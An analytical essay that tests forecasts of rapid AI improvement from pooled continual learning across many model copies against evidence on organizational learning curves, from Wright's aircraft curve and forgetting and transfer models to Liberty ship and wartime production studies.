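# What organizational learning curves suggest about AI systems that pool their experience

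## The forecast about pooled AI learning and how learning curves are measured

Some forecasters expect AI systems to improve suddenly once they can learn on the job, because a developer could then combine what every running copy learns. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made a widely read version of this argument in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2, 2025). Most of what a human employee learns in a year on the job never reaches colleagues. An AI model, however, consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that anyone with the file can copy exactly. A company can run many thousands of copies at once, and if one copy changed its weights by learning something useful, the others could in principle receive the same change.

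Most of the essay explains why this had not yet happened. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools out of large language models for his podcast, which rewrote transcripts, picked clips to post and helped draft essays. He rated the results five out of ten, and they did not improve with practice. A model would pick up his style partway through a session and lose it when the session ended, while his human editors kept noticing small things and got very good. Patel concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, more than because of raw intelligence. A model that gained this ability would therefore become much more valuable. It could also merge the lessons of all its copies, which no employee can do, so a single system would in effect be practicing every job in the economy. Such an AI, Patel wrote, "might functionally become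 a superintelligence quite rapidly" (a system far more capable than any human), even without further algorithmic progress.

Patel did not think this was close. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does, and he expected clumsy early versions to give plenty of warning. Later in 2025 he added that he did not expect runaway gains for the first model with some of this ability.

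The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected several replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, and two of them bear on how pooling would work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. In the scenario, developers add an extra round of training every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. There is no single breakthrough at the start.

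Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, roughly estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use about 10²⁷, or some three thousand times as many. If a model could learn as much from each experience as a talented person does, with as little computation, existing hardware would already be enough for vastly superhuman AI. Greenblatt took this as a reason to expect that AI will either keep learning less from each example than people do or use more computation to learn from it. If it uses more computation, the rapid rise that Patel described could be much slower.

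### Firms as a reference class

These disagreements are hard to settle by argument because nobody has yet watched a general-purpose AI pool the experience of a whole economy. One alternative is to look for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to base a forecast on. For example, someone who wants to know how long a planned bridge will take to build can study the engineer's schedule or look up how long earlier bridges of that size took. Using earlier bridges ignores what is special about the new one, but their build times include delays that no schedule lists.

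Firms are a candidate for the class because they already pool learning. Many workers do similar jobs, often at several sites, and what one learns may reach the others through conversation, manuals, redesigned tools or changed procedures. Firms already keep records that show the results, such as labor hours and defects. In a review of the research, *Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes*, Argote, Lee and Park (2021) report that organizations in many industries typically perform better as they gain experience, but at a decreasing rate.

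An obvious objection to applying evidence from firms to AI is that a developer can copy a model, but a firm cannot copy a skilled worker. We therefore need to separate the reasons firms stop improving. A factory that stopped improving because its welders quit provides little evidence about AI models, which do not quit. But copying would not obviously help if the factory stopped because the remaining improvements were hard to find. To distinguish these cases, we need some way to measure how fast an organization learns, how much knowledge it retains and how much transfers between sites.

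### Wright's curve

The standard measure comes from aircraft manufacture. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published a study of how the cost of an airplane changes with the quantity built. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* recounts that Wright plotted cost against each airplane's place in the production sequence and got a curve that fell steeply and then flattened. On logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the curve became a straight line. The samples were small, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one of Wright's series and fewer than 40 in another.

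A straight line on such a plot means that each doubling of output cuts cost by the same percentage. Benkard writes in *Learning and Forgetting* that Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt a "20 percent learning curve" as their rule. Hirschmann (1964) illustrates the rule in *Profit from the Learning Curve* with the fourth plane, which took only 80% as much direct labor as the second.

In symbols, the relation is

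cost = a × Q^(−b)

Q is cumulative output up to and including a given unit, and "cost" is the cost of that unit, often measured in labor hours. The constant a is the cost of the first unit. The learning exponent b sets how steeply the curve falls, and b = 0 means no improvement.

The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls when output doubles. Dividing the cost at twice a given level of output by the cost at that level cancels a and Q and leaves a ratio of 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.3, the ratio is about 0.81, and cost falls by about 19% with every doubling. Wright's 20% corresponds to b = 0.322.

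Suppose the first unit takes 1,000 hours and b is 0.3. The tenth unit takes 1,000 × 10^(−0.3), or about 501 hours, and the hundredth about 251. Each tenfold increase in output roughly halves the labor. The first nine additional units therefore bring a saving of 499 hours per unit, and the next ninety bring only 250 more. Small differences in the exponent add up over such a range:

| Learning exponent b | Learning rate | First unit | Tenth unit | Hundredth unit |
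| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.152 | 10% | 1,000 hours | 705 hours | 497 hours |
| 0.300 | 19% | 1,000 hours | 501 hours | 251 hours |
| 0.322 | 20% | 1,000 hours | 476 hours | 227 hours |
| 0.472 | 28% | 1,000 hours | 337 hours | 114 hours |

The last row uses the exponent Mishina obtained by fitting the simple formula to Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber. Researchers usually fit the formula by taking logarithms of both sides, which turns it into a straight line with slope −b, and then finding the line that best matches the data.

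Two conventions cause confusion when people compare published figures. Engineers often label a curve by what remains after a doubling, so their "80 percent curve" has a learning rate of 20%. Some also apply the formula to the average cost of all units so far, a version that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) associates with Wright in its *Cumulative Average Formulation*. In GAO's example, the first 10 units cost $100 each on average and the first 20 cost $90, so the second 10 must have averaged $80. After many units, average cost and unit cost fall by the same percentage per doubling, but the latest unit costs less than the average.

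The formula has held up well as a description. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* reports that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and MIT compared several mathematical laws for the costs of technologies and found Wright's the most accurate.

The explanation for it is less certain. Wright listed several causes for the fall in cost: workers became more proficient, fewer changes interrupted them, machine setup time was spread over more airplanes, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Only some of these are learning in the everyday sense, and Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve. Wright also chose cumulative output as the measure of experience partly for convenience, because airplanes took so long to build, and in such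 small numbers, that a weekly or monthly rate of output would have been awkward to calculate. Mishina thinks it quite possible that Wright did not mind which of the two he used.

### Experience that fades, and experience from elsewhere

Wright's formula gives an airplane built ten years ago the same weight as one built last month. That is hard to believe of a factory where most of the workers have since left. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple therefore replaced cumulative output with a stock that can shrink, in a 1990 study of wartime shipbuilding whose method Benkard later applied to airliners. With months as the unit of time, the knowledge stock is

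K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the experience still effective in month t, K(t−1) is the same quantity a month earlier, and q(t) is the number of units built during month t. Retention, λ (lambda), is the share of the previous month's experience that is still effective. K replaces Q in the cost formula. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and K equals cumulative output.

When the parameter is below 1, steady production can raise the knowledge stock only to a ceiling. Suppose a new factory builds 10 airplanes a month and retains 90% of its stock from one month to the next. After a year it has built 120 airplanes, and its stock is worth about 72. After two years it has built 240, and its stock is worth about 92. The stock can never pass 100, because at that level the factory loses 10 airplanes' worth of experience a month, as much as it gains. With b = 0.3, Wright's formula predicts that labor per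 airplane falls by 19% over the second year, since cumulative output doubles. With forgetting, it falls by about 7%, and soon it nearly stops falling. If the factory closes for six months when its stock is near 100, the stock drops to about 53, and the next airplane takes about 21% more labor than the last one before the closure.

Retention is hard to estimate when production is steady. In Benkard's example, the records of a steady military contract might fit two explanations equally well: a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting, or a learning rate of 25% with 5% forgetting. The data can separate the two only if output rises and falls, so factories with disrupted production are the most informative.

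Another extension deals with transfer, the extent to which experience at one site helps another. Each site gets its own knowledge stock, and a fraction of what the other sites produce goes into it:

K_i(t) = λK_i(t−1) + q_i(t) + θ × (output of all other sites in month t)

The subscript i marks the site, and θ (theta) is the transfer term, normally between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 each site learns only from its own production, and at θ = 1 a unit built at any other site adds as much experience as one built at home. If ten plants each build 10 units a month and θ is 0.2, each plant's stock of experience grows by 28 units a month, 10 from its own production plus a fifth of the 90 built at the other plants. With complete transfer it would grow by 100. Benkard used a term of this form to measure how much practice carried over between two models of the same airliner.

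In these terms, Patel's forecast is a claim about θ and λ. Each copy of a model takes the place of a site, and q_i(t) is the work that copy does. For the forecast to hold, θ must be close to 1 across an enormous number of copies doing different jobs, and λ must be high enough that new lessons do not push out old ones. Exact duplication is a reason to expect a high θ, at least between copies doing the same kind of work. But θ also depends on how much the jobs overlap, and a lesson from a law office may not help a copy in a warehouse.

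### Three routes for pooling what AI copies learn

Talking with a user does not by itself change a model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in early 2026 that a leading model's weights stay frozen once it is deployed, and that when an assistant seems to remember a user, it is looking things up in a separate database. Pooling experience therefore needs some additional mechanism.

One route is shared written notes or skills. One copy writes down what worked, as text or code, and other copies read it before they start. Such notes are in everyday use in late 2026, though mostly within one user's account or one organization's projects. Patel doubted that they could convey much. He compared them to teaching the saxophone by handing each new student written instructions based on the last student's mistakes, and he complained that the programming assistant Claude Code would undo a hard-won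 improvement because its summary had left out the reason for it. Zvi thought this could be fixed by putting the reason in a comment next to the code, where the assistant will see it.

A developer can also train one model on records from many copies and then give everyone the updated version. This method is also in commercial use; the company behind the code editor Cursor trains models on its users' sessions. But new training can overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer describes two common precautions: mixing old material with the new, and leaving the original weights unchanged while training a small set of additional ones.

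The remaining route is to train copies separately and merge their weights, for instance by averaging them. Google has long improved its phone keyboard's predictions by averaging updates computed on many phones. Developers of large language models merge separately trained versions while building a model, but as of late 2026, merging what deployed copies have learned at work still appears to be mainly a research method.

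## What a power law implies when a million copies share experience

Patel himself came to expect that pooling would help less and less as the number of copies grew. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he relayed AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that copies doing specialized jobs could bring their lessons back to a central model for batch training. In Patel's example, each of the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, and each of the next thousand would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would learn anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed, and he would not be surprised if improvement followed a power law in the number of copies.

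Wright's curve is a power law. If every copy does the same amount of work, doubling the copies doubles the total experience, so Patel's guess applies Wright's curve to all the copies together instead of to a factory. He gave no exponent or data. How much a million copies would gain depends on the exponent and on whether the power law still holds at that much experience. Both depend on why learning curves follow a power law.

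### Problems that no copy has met yet

One possible reason is that common problems come up early, while rare ones keep turning up for a long time. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked this out for a very simple learner, which memorizes the answer to every problem it meets and fails only on problems it has not met. Let p_k be the share of the work that involves problem k. The chance that this problem has not come up in n trials is (1 − p_k)^n, and the chance that it comes up next is p_k. Multiplying the two and adding up over all problems gives the expected error rate:

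error rate after n trials = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n

Statisticians call this quantity the expected missing mass. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, note that it matters in almost any sampling from a large set, such as the fish in a pond or the words in a language.

How fast the error rate falls depends on how common the rare problems are. Suppose the k-th most common problem has a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1 so that the shares can add up to one. After n trials, the learner has probably met the problems with frequencies well above 1/n and missed most of those well below it. Ignoring constants, the dividing line is at k = n^(1/α). The share of the work beyond any given k is roughly k^(−(α−1)), and putting the dividing line into this expression gives

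share of work involving unseen problems ≈ n^(−(1−1/α))

With α = 1.5, the exponent is 1/3. After a thousand trials, the learner knows roughly the hundred most common problems, and 10% of its work still involves something new. After a million trials, it knows roughly ten thousand, and 1% of its work involves something new. A learning exponent of 0.3 corresponds to an α of about 1.43.

A long tail of rare problems therefore favors pooling less than one might think. At α = 1.1, the millionth consultant still has plenty to discover, but the exponent is only 0.09, so going from a thousand trials to a million does not quite halve the errors. At α = 2, the same increase cuts them by a factor of about 32, and hardly anything new remains afterward. However, the formula weights all errors equally. If a rare problem can ruin a client, finding it may be worth far more than its frequency suggests.

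If a job has a limited number of problems, the share not yet seen eventually falls faster than a power law. With 10,000 equally common problems, the unseen share after n trials is about e^(−n/10,000), which is 37% after 10,000 trials and less than 0.01% after 100,000. Hutter also tested the theory on the words of a book. A power law fitted reasonably well at first, but the errors later fell faster than it predicted because the book contained a limited number of different words.

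This account is weakest in its assumption that a system only memorizes. A good consultant can often help an unfamiliar client by reasoning from similar ones, and Hutter calls his model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied networks that can generalize, training them on strings of symbols from an artificial grammar with some rules much more common than others. When the networks had to classify strings, errors eventually fell with the exponent Hutter derived, but only after a long initial phase. For predicting the next symbol, which resembles the task on which developers first train language models, the theory gave an exponent that depended on the grammar's layered structure instead of the rules' frequencies. So rare problems could plausibly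 produce a power law, but we could not reliably predict a language model's exponent by counting them.

### Search and noise

Factories also improve at tasks they have already done thousands of times, by finding cheaper ways to do them. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, derived a power law from random search through a fixed set of technical possibilities. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give a simple version. A process has a cost between 0 and 1. Each attempt draws a new cost at random from that range, and the factory adopts it only if it is lower. When the cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and when it is 0.01, one in a hundred does. A success halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls, and the average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t).

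That is a learning exponent of 1 in the long run, much steeper than the curves of real factories. McNerney and colleagues attribute the difference to parts that depend on one another. If changing one part also changes the costs of others, an attempt that affects d parts helps only when their total cost falls. The exponent then becomes 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard a single part is to improve. With γ = 1 and d = 3, the exponent is 1/3, which gives a learning rate of about 21%, close to Wright's. The number of parts in the design does not affect the exponent. But one heavily connected part can hold back the rest, and costs then stay flat for long periods between sudden drops.

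This theory seems to favor pooling because it treats each attempt as an independent draw, so a million simultaneous attempts are worth as much as a million in sequence. Treating attempts as independent probably overstates the value of running them in parallel. McNerney and colleagues point out that an intelligent designer who knows past and present designs should do better than random search. But a designer who builds on the last improvement has to wait for it, and a million copies working in parallel cannot take all the steps at once. Muth's theory also implies that cost reductions eventually stop, as one would expect of a search through a fixed set of possibilities.

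Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, arrive at a limit for another reason. In their model, someone has to choose a setting, such as the speed of a production line, before knowing what will turn out best that day. The best setting varies at random around an average that the person does not know. Each day supplies one more observation, and the person revises the estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For a job with a single task, the expected loss after n trials, as a share of the highest possible output, is

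expected loss = v_n + s², where v_n = 1 / (1/v_0 + n/s²)

Here v_0 is the initial uncertainty about the average, v_n is the uncertainty that remains, and s² is the day-to-day variance of the best setting. Experience shrinks v_n toward zero but does not change s². If v_0 is 0.4 and s² is 0.1, the loss starts at 50%, falls to 18% after one trial and 11% after ten, and never goes below 10%.

The model includes pooling. A worker with m − 1 colleagues receives 1 + μ(m − 1) observations in the time it would take to make one alone, where μ plays the same role as the transfer term θ. Sharing brings everyone to the floor sooner but doesn't move it. Jovanovic and Nyarko fitted the model to twelve learning curves, including those of munitions workers, insurance agents and a steel plant. Most of the fits were good, although the model tended to predict too much learning early and too little later. Because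 output has an upper limit in their model, a power law can approximate the curve only in its early stages.

In a comment on the paper, the economist Zvi Griliches objected that people who have learned one task move on to another, so diminishing returns on each task need not slow them down overall. The same could be true of AI systems that keep taking on new kinds of work. A power law for consultants describes progress at consulting, but it does not predict how many other jobs the same AI model could begin to learn.

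### From one copy to a million

Suppose a million copies do the same kind of work and their error rate follows a learning curve with b = 0.3. Economists measured about the same exponent for defects at a car assembly plant, and McNerney and colleagues give 0.32 as typical for technologies. None of the results below is an estimate for a real AI system.

If a million copies share everything they learn in a month, each has a million times as much experience to draw on as a copy that learns alone for that month. Its error rate is then 1,000,000^(−0.3), or about 1.6%, of the lone copy's. The lone copy would need about 83,000 years to reach the same error rate.

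The first thousand copies provide much of this gain, cutting the error rate to 12.6% of a single copy's. Going from a thousand copies to a million cuts errors by another factor of about eight. A developer that already trains on thousands of users' sessions would already have the first part of the gain. The calculation also applies the curve across twenty doublings of experience, whereas Wright's longest series of airplanes covered about seven.

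If only a tenth of each copy's experience is useful to the others (θ = 0.1), the pool has the useful experience of about 100,000 copies, and its error rate is about 3% of the lone copy's instead of 1.6%. On this curve, errors halve with each tenfold increase in experience, so losing nine-tenths of what the others learn only doubles the error rate.

Suppose the copies forget, retaining 75% of their knowledge from one month to the next, about what Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated for wartime shipyards. The knowledge of the lone copy and of the pool then each levels off at 1/(1 − 0.75), or four, months of its own output, so the pool's error rate is still 1.6% of the lone copy's. But the pool's knowledge reaches 97% of its ceiling within a year, and its errors then almost stop falling. Without forgetting, another nine years of the same work would have halved them. Pooling therefore gives a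 one-time gain, and any large further gain has to come from more copies or better retention.

Copies may also repeat one another's experience. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of sources is equally correlated, the standard formula is

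effective number of copies = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of copies, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of them. Statisticians use the formula for averages of correlated measurements, so applying it to experience is an analogy. With ρ = 0.01, two copies are worth 1.98 independent ones, and someone comparing them would notice little overlap. But a thousand copies are worth only 91, and a million are worth just under 100. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, includes a proof that the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. The million-copy pool's error rate is therefore about 25% of a lone copy's, and almost all of that reduction comes from the first thousand copies.

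The correlation could double-count repetition that the learning exponent already reflects, because a single copy also meets the same problems again and again. It should cover only the additional similarity between copies, for example because they serve similar customers or because identical weights lead them to try the same things. Even so, 0.01 is a modest value. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine different models, although correlated errors are not the same as overlapping experience.

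The ceiling also depends on ρ staying constant as the number of copies grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, consider teams of AI agents in which the correlation falls with team size in proportion to N^(−β). If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, roughly as N^β, and there is no ceiling. At β = 0.25, 10,000 times as many copies would bring ten times as much effective experience. A developer might achieve something like this by sending new copies to new kinds of customers, but lessons from such varied work would probably be less useful to the other copies, so θ would fall as well.

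The remaining change is a floor on the error rate. Suppose that no amount of experience can remove a tenth of the lone copy's errors, perhaps because they come from the kind of noise that Jovanovic and Nyarko describe. Pooling shrinks the other nine-tenths to 1.6% of their former size, so about 11% of the lone copy's errors remain. With a billion copies, just over 10% would still remain.

| Assumption | Error rate with 1,000 copies (lone copy = 100%) | Error rate with 1,000,000 copies (lone copy = 100%) |
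| --- | --- | --- |
| Full pooling | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| A tenth of experience transfers | 25% | 3.2% |
| Retention of 0.75 a month | 12.6%, then nearly level | 1.6%, then nearly level |
| Correlation of 0.01 | 26% | 25% |
| Floor at a tenth of the lone copy's errors | 21% | 11% |

Under these assumptions, overlap and floors matter far more than partial transfer when there are many copies. At a thousand copies, a transfer of one-tenth and a correlation of 0.01 do about equal harm. At a million, transfer would have to fall to about one ten-thousandth to do as much harm as that correlation. With a million copies, a constant correlation of about 0.00001 would double the pool's errors, as would a floor at 1.6% of the lone copy's error rate.

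## Liberty ships and American war production: how much of the curve was learning

The calculations for a million copies treated a measured learning exponent as the effect of experience. But the exponent only describes how fast costs fell as output accumulated, whatever the cause. If half of the fall came from machinery added over the same years, pooling experience would not speed up that half. Economists have argued for decades about how much experience lowered costs in one case in particular, the mass production of American cargo ships during the Second World War.

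The US Maritime Commission, which bought merchant ships for the government, ordered a single standard design called the Liberty ship. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of them in four years. They used a method that Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, describes as revolutionary for shipbuilding. Workers welded large sections of the ship in inland areas of the yard, and cranes lifted the sections onto the ways, the berths where workers assembled the hull before launch. The yards and most of their workers were new. American shipbuilding employed 63,000 people in 1935 and 1,722,000 in 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1944).

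The California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) in Los Angeles used 1.73 million labor hours on its first Liberty ship and about 475,000 on its last. Building time fell from 273 days to 48. At the three other largest yards, labor per ship fell by between 50% and 70%. Calship built 336 Liberty ships, a little over eight doublings of output, so comparing only its first and last ships would suggest a learning rate of about 14%.

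Allen Searle, who brought these gains to economists' attention in 1945, estimated that each doubling of a yard's output cut labor per ship by between 12% and 24%. In 1965 Leonard Rapping combined the records of fifteen yards and fitted a production function, a formula that relates a yard's output to what goes into it:

monthly output = A × e^(gt) × W^m × L^n × Q^c

W is the number of ways, which Rapping used as a stand-in for capital equipment, L is hours worked, and Q is the yard's cumulative output. The term e^(gt) is a steady trend, which would pick up general technical progress. Rapping's estimates of c averaged 0.23, so a yard that had doubled its cumulative output could produce about 17% more from the same ways and labor. Once cumulative output was in the formula, the passage of time made no significant difference, which seemed to favor experience over general progress as the explanation.

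The economist Robert Lucas wrote in 1993 that this evidence was exceptional for "the cleanness of the experiment, not the behavior it documents so beautifully." The experiment seemed clean because every yard built the same ship, so a fall in hours could not come from a simpler design. The number of shipways in a given yard hardly changed, so capital seemed constant too. Rapping had urged "extreme caution" in interpreting the results, but few later authors repeated the warning.

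### Cranes, unfinished yards and cracked hulls

Peter Thompson went to the National Archives to check how well controlled the experiment had been, and found that Calship had kept adding equipment while the number of ways stayed about the same. The money approved in early 1941 for the ways and their supporting plant was about a third of the eventual total. In January 1942, after Calship had started nineteen ships, the Maritime Commission approved $2.8 million for more prefabrication buildings and automatic welding. In June, after Calship had started fifty, the Commission approved another $1.9 million, partly for larger cranes that let workers assemble bigger sections before lifting them.

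Cumulative investment therefore rose almost in step with cumulative output, with a correlation of 0.91 on logarithmic scales. When Thompson fitted Rapping's formula to Calship's records, the exponent on cumulative output was 0.30. Replacing output with investment gave an exponent of 0.34. An economist with only one of these series would therefore attribute the productivity gains to either experience or new equipment, depending on which series it was.

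The large approvals for investment coincided with new orders. Calship won a contract for 109 more ships on the day of the January approval and one for 60 more on the day of the June approval. Officials justified the spending by saying they needed to deliver more ships faster. Some of the investment may still have resulted from learning, since managers might have to build ships for a while before they know which cranes they need. Vice Admiral H. L. Vickery of the Maritime Commission went from yard to yard telling managers what other yards were doing better, and he often suggested new equipment himself.

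The earliest ships are also a poor starting point because the yards were still being built. Calship laid its first keel in May 1941, four months after work on the yard began. A yard in Maine had four ships under construction when only three of its seven planned cranes were working, and workers were welding two of those ships largely by hand. Calship's twentieth ship took 157 days from keel to delivery, while the twenty-first, started two weeks later, took 119. Thompson inferred that the yard had only then come into full use, and attributed the entire 45% reduction in labor over the first twenty ships to the yard's completion.

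Some of the ships that were built faster were also built worse. In January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady* split in two in calm water at its dock in Oregon. By June 1946, 103 Liberty vessels had suffered fractures serious enough to endanger or sink them, and another 291 had suffered lesser ones. Investigators found that bonuses for fast work had led some welders to fill a groove with loose metal and cover it with a thin weld. Thompson compared 306 Calship ships and found that those built with fewer hours of labor were more likely to crack, even after allowing for the date of construction. For ships begun before design changes in May 1943, the predicted chance of a fracture rose from about zero at 1.25 million hours of direct labor to nearly a third at 350,000. But the fractures explain little of the gain in productivity. Thompson converted them into hours of repair and lost service, and the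 expected loss never exceeded 3% of the labor that the first ship had taken.

In the 1997 paper's final accounting, growth in capital explained most of the fall in labor per ship after the first twenty. On average, about 5% of the fall remained unexplained, and Thompson concluded that there was no room left for learning by doing.

That conclusion is too strong, because the method could hardly have detected learning even if it had occurred. Thompson's formula for labor per ship had terms for capital and employment but none for experience. It also used cumulative output to correct for errors in the capital figures, which is valid only if experience has no separate effect on labor. Otherwise, the estimated effect of capital would tend to include the effect of experience. Thompson estimated that 1% more capital cut labor by 1.6%, so doubling a yard's equipment would cut labor by two-thirds, which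 seems too large an effect for cranes and welding machines. A learning curve is also steepest over the first twenty ships. With an exponent of 0.2, Wright's formula predicts a 45% fall in labor between the first ship and the twentieth, which equals the entire fall that Thompson attributed to unfinished yards.

The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* is more moderate and is the better guide. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) estimates a rate of learning with the new capital data included, instead of leaving experience out. He finds that the estimate is sensitive to those data and concludes that the yards achieved part of the measured gain by lowering quality. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, take the published paper to mean that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning and that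 most of the improvement came from more capital, which still leaves a smaller share for learning. Thompson (2007) also used the archival records to estimate forgetting in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, and put it far below earlier figures and possibly at zero.

### How a factory that learns nothing can have a learning curve

Calship's problems can arise elsewhere. Suppose a yard buys a better crane every time its total output doubles. Each crane cuts labor per ship by 15%, and nobody learns anything. On logarithmic scales, the yard's labor hours per ship still fall in a straight line as total output grows, with a learning rate of 15%. If the owners stop buying cranes, the improvement stops, no matter how many more ships the yard builds.

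Falling quality can also make learning look faster than it is. Suppose a workshop spends ten hours on each chair, including two checking the joints. By the time its output has doubled, it has dropped the checks, and each chair takes eight hours. In the records this looks like a learning rate of 20%, but the whole saving comes from skipping the checks, and some customers later find faulty joints.

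Causation can also run from cost to output. Suppose a product gets 5% cheaper every year because its raw materials do, and every 1% off the price raises sales by 3%. Output then grows by about 15% a year. The plot of cost against cumulative output has an exponent of 5/15, or one-third, which is a learning rate of 21%. That is almost exactly Wright's figure for airplanes, but here it reflects only how strongly buyers respond to price, so subsidizing early production would not lower later costs.

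The same problem arose in shipyards. According to the historian Frederic Lane, the Maritime Commission ordered more ships from the West Coast yards because of their outstanding record. A yard that improved quickly for any reason would therefore accumulate a large output.

The economist William Nordhaus put the problem into a small model in 2014, which Lafond and colleagues restate. Cost depends on experience and on a trend that has nothing to do with experience, while sales depend on price and on a trend of their own:

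cost = a × Q^(−b) × e^(−rt)

annual sales = D × cost^(−ε) × e^(dt)

As before, Q is cumulative output and b is the true learning exponent. The rate r is how fast cost would fall without any experience, and d is how fast sales would grow at a constant price. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Price is equal to cost, and D is a constant. If output grows exponentially, someone who plots cost against cumulative output will find

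measured exponent = (r + bd) / (rε + d)

This equals b when r is zero, but generally not otherwise. With a true exponent of 0.1, an outside trend of 5% a year, sales growth of 10% a year at constant prices and an elasticity of 1, the measured exponent is 0.4. The learning rate estimated from the plot is then 24%, when the true rate is 7%. Thompson's 2012 paper on cost and cumulative quantity made a similar point by simulation. Cost in the simulated data depended only on time and on random shocks that faded gradually, and buyers responded to price, yet standard regressions still showed an effect of experience.

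Adding a time trend to the regression cannot separate the effect of experience from that of time when output grows at a constant rate, because cumulative output soon grows at the same rate and its logarithm is then a straight line in time. If output grows by 20% a year and cost falls by 6%, the data fit three explanations equally well: a learning exponent of 0.3 with no trend, a 6% trend with no learning, and an exponent of 0.15 with a 3% trend. If the growth of output doubled to 40%, cost would fall by 12% a year under the first explanation, 6% under the second and 9% under the third.

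Ups and downs in production give only limited help in separating learning from other changes over time, because cumulative output smooths them out. In the data Nordhaus examined, including a time trend changed some estimates of the learning exponent more than tenfold.

### Wartime demand as a natural experiment

To get around these problems, we would want output that changes for reasons unrelated to cost and does not grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer argue that wartime production met both conditions. The armed forces bought what they needed for the fighting, and a procurement review board observed in 1943 that "a war cannot be run like an industry." In 1940 the government's criteria for placing contracts included price. By March 1942 it had dropped price and used only three criteria: speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the most difficult items, and choosing firms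 that needed little additional machinery.

Production also rose steeply, leveled off and then fell. Ford started making an armored car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut back sharply by the following spring. Labor hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. If large-scale production alone had reduced the hours, they should have risen again when output dropped. A general trend could still explain the decline, and ruling that out requires many products with different histories.

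Lafond and colleagues assembled three data sets. The first has 152 series of monthly labor hours, mostly for aircraft at particular plants, but also for ships and Ford's vehicles. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third contains indexes of contract prices for the War Department and its branches. For each data set, the researchers estimated how cost changed with experience, first without a time trend and then with one.

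| Data | Learning rate, experience alone | Learning rate with a time trend included | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor hours, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The paper concludes that experience and the trend each account for about half of the fall in cost. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes them as important "in roughly similar proportions." Reading the effect of experience directly from the usual plot would therefore have exaggerated it, by nearly a factor of two for unit costs.

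Results also varied widely around the average. The labor data come largely from aircraft, which improved unusually fast. Prices at the branch that bought clothing and other common goods rose during the war, and the researchers left that branch out of their main estimate for contract prices. For medical and chemical supplies, adding a time trend changed the sign of the estimated effect of experience. When the researchers let each branch have its own trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The same test barely changed the labor results.

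I would put more weight on the rough size of the trend than on the exact split between learning and other causes, because the natural experiment controls for only some of the confounds.

The researchers had no product-level data on investment or research spending, so their estimates of the effect of experience include the effects of anything else that grew along with a product's output, as Calship's new cranes would. Wartime contracts gave firms little incentive to cut costs, because the government mostly renegotiated prices to match actual production costs. Learning might be faster where firms keep the savings.

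### Bomber plants under pressure

Boeing's main plant in Seattle contrasts with Calship because new equipment cannot explain most of its improvement. Mishina reports that direct labor per B-17 airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. Boeing had made 96% of its wartime investment in the plant by the end of 1942, and the number of workers peaked that February. Boeing had designed the expanded plant for 75 airplanes a month, but the plant delivered 362 in March 1944.

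The workers had not become master craftsmen either. Many of the skilled men had enlisted or become supervisors, and turnover among their replacements was high. Boeing employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, which means that many workers at the peak had held a factory job for only a year or two. Falling quality is also an unlikely explanation. The army inspected every airplane rigorously, later versions carried more armament, and crews came to regard the B-17 as exceptionally rugged.

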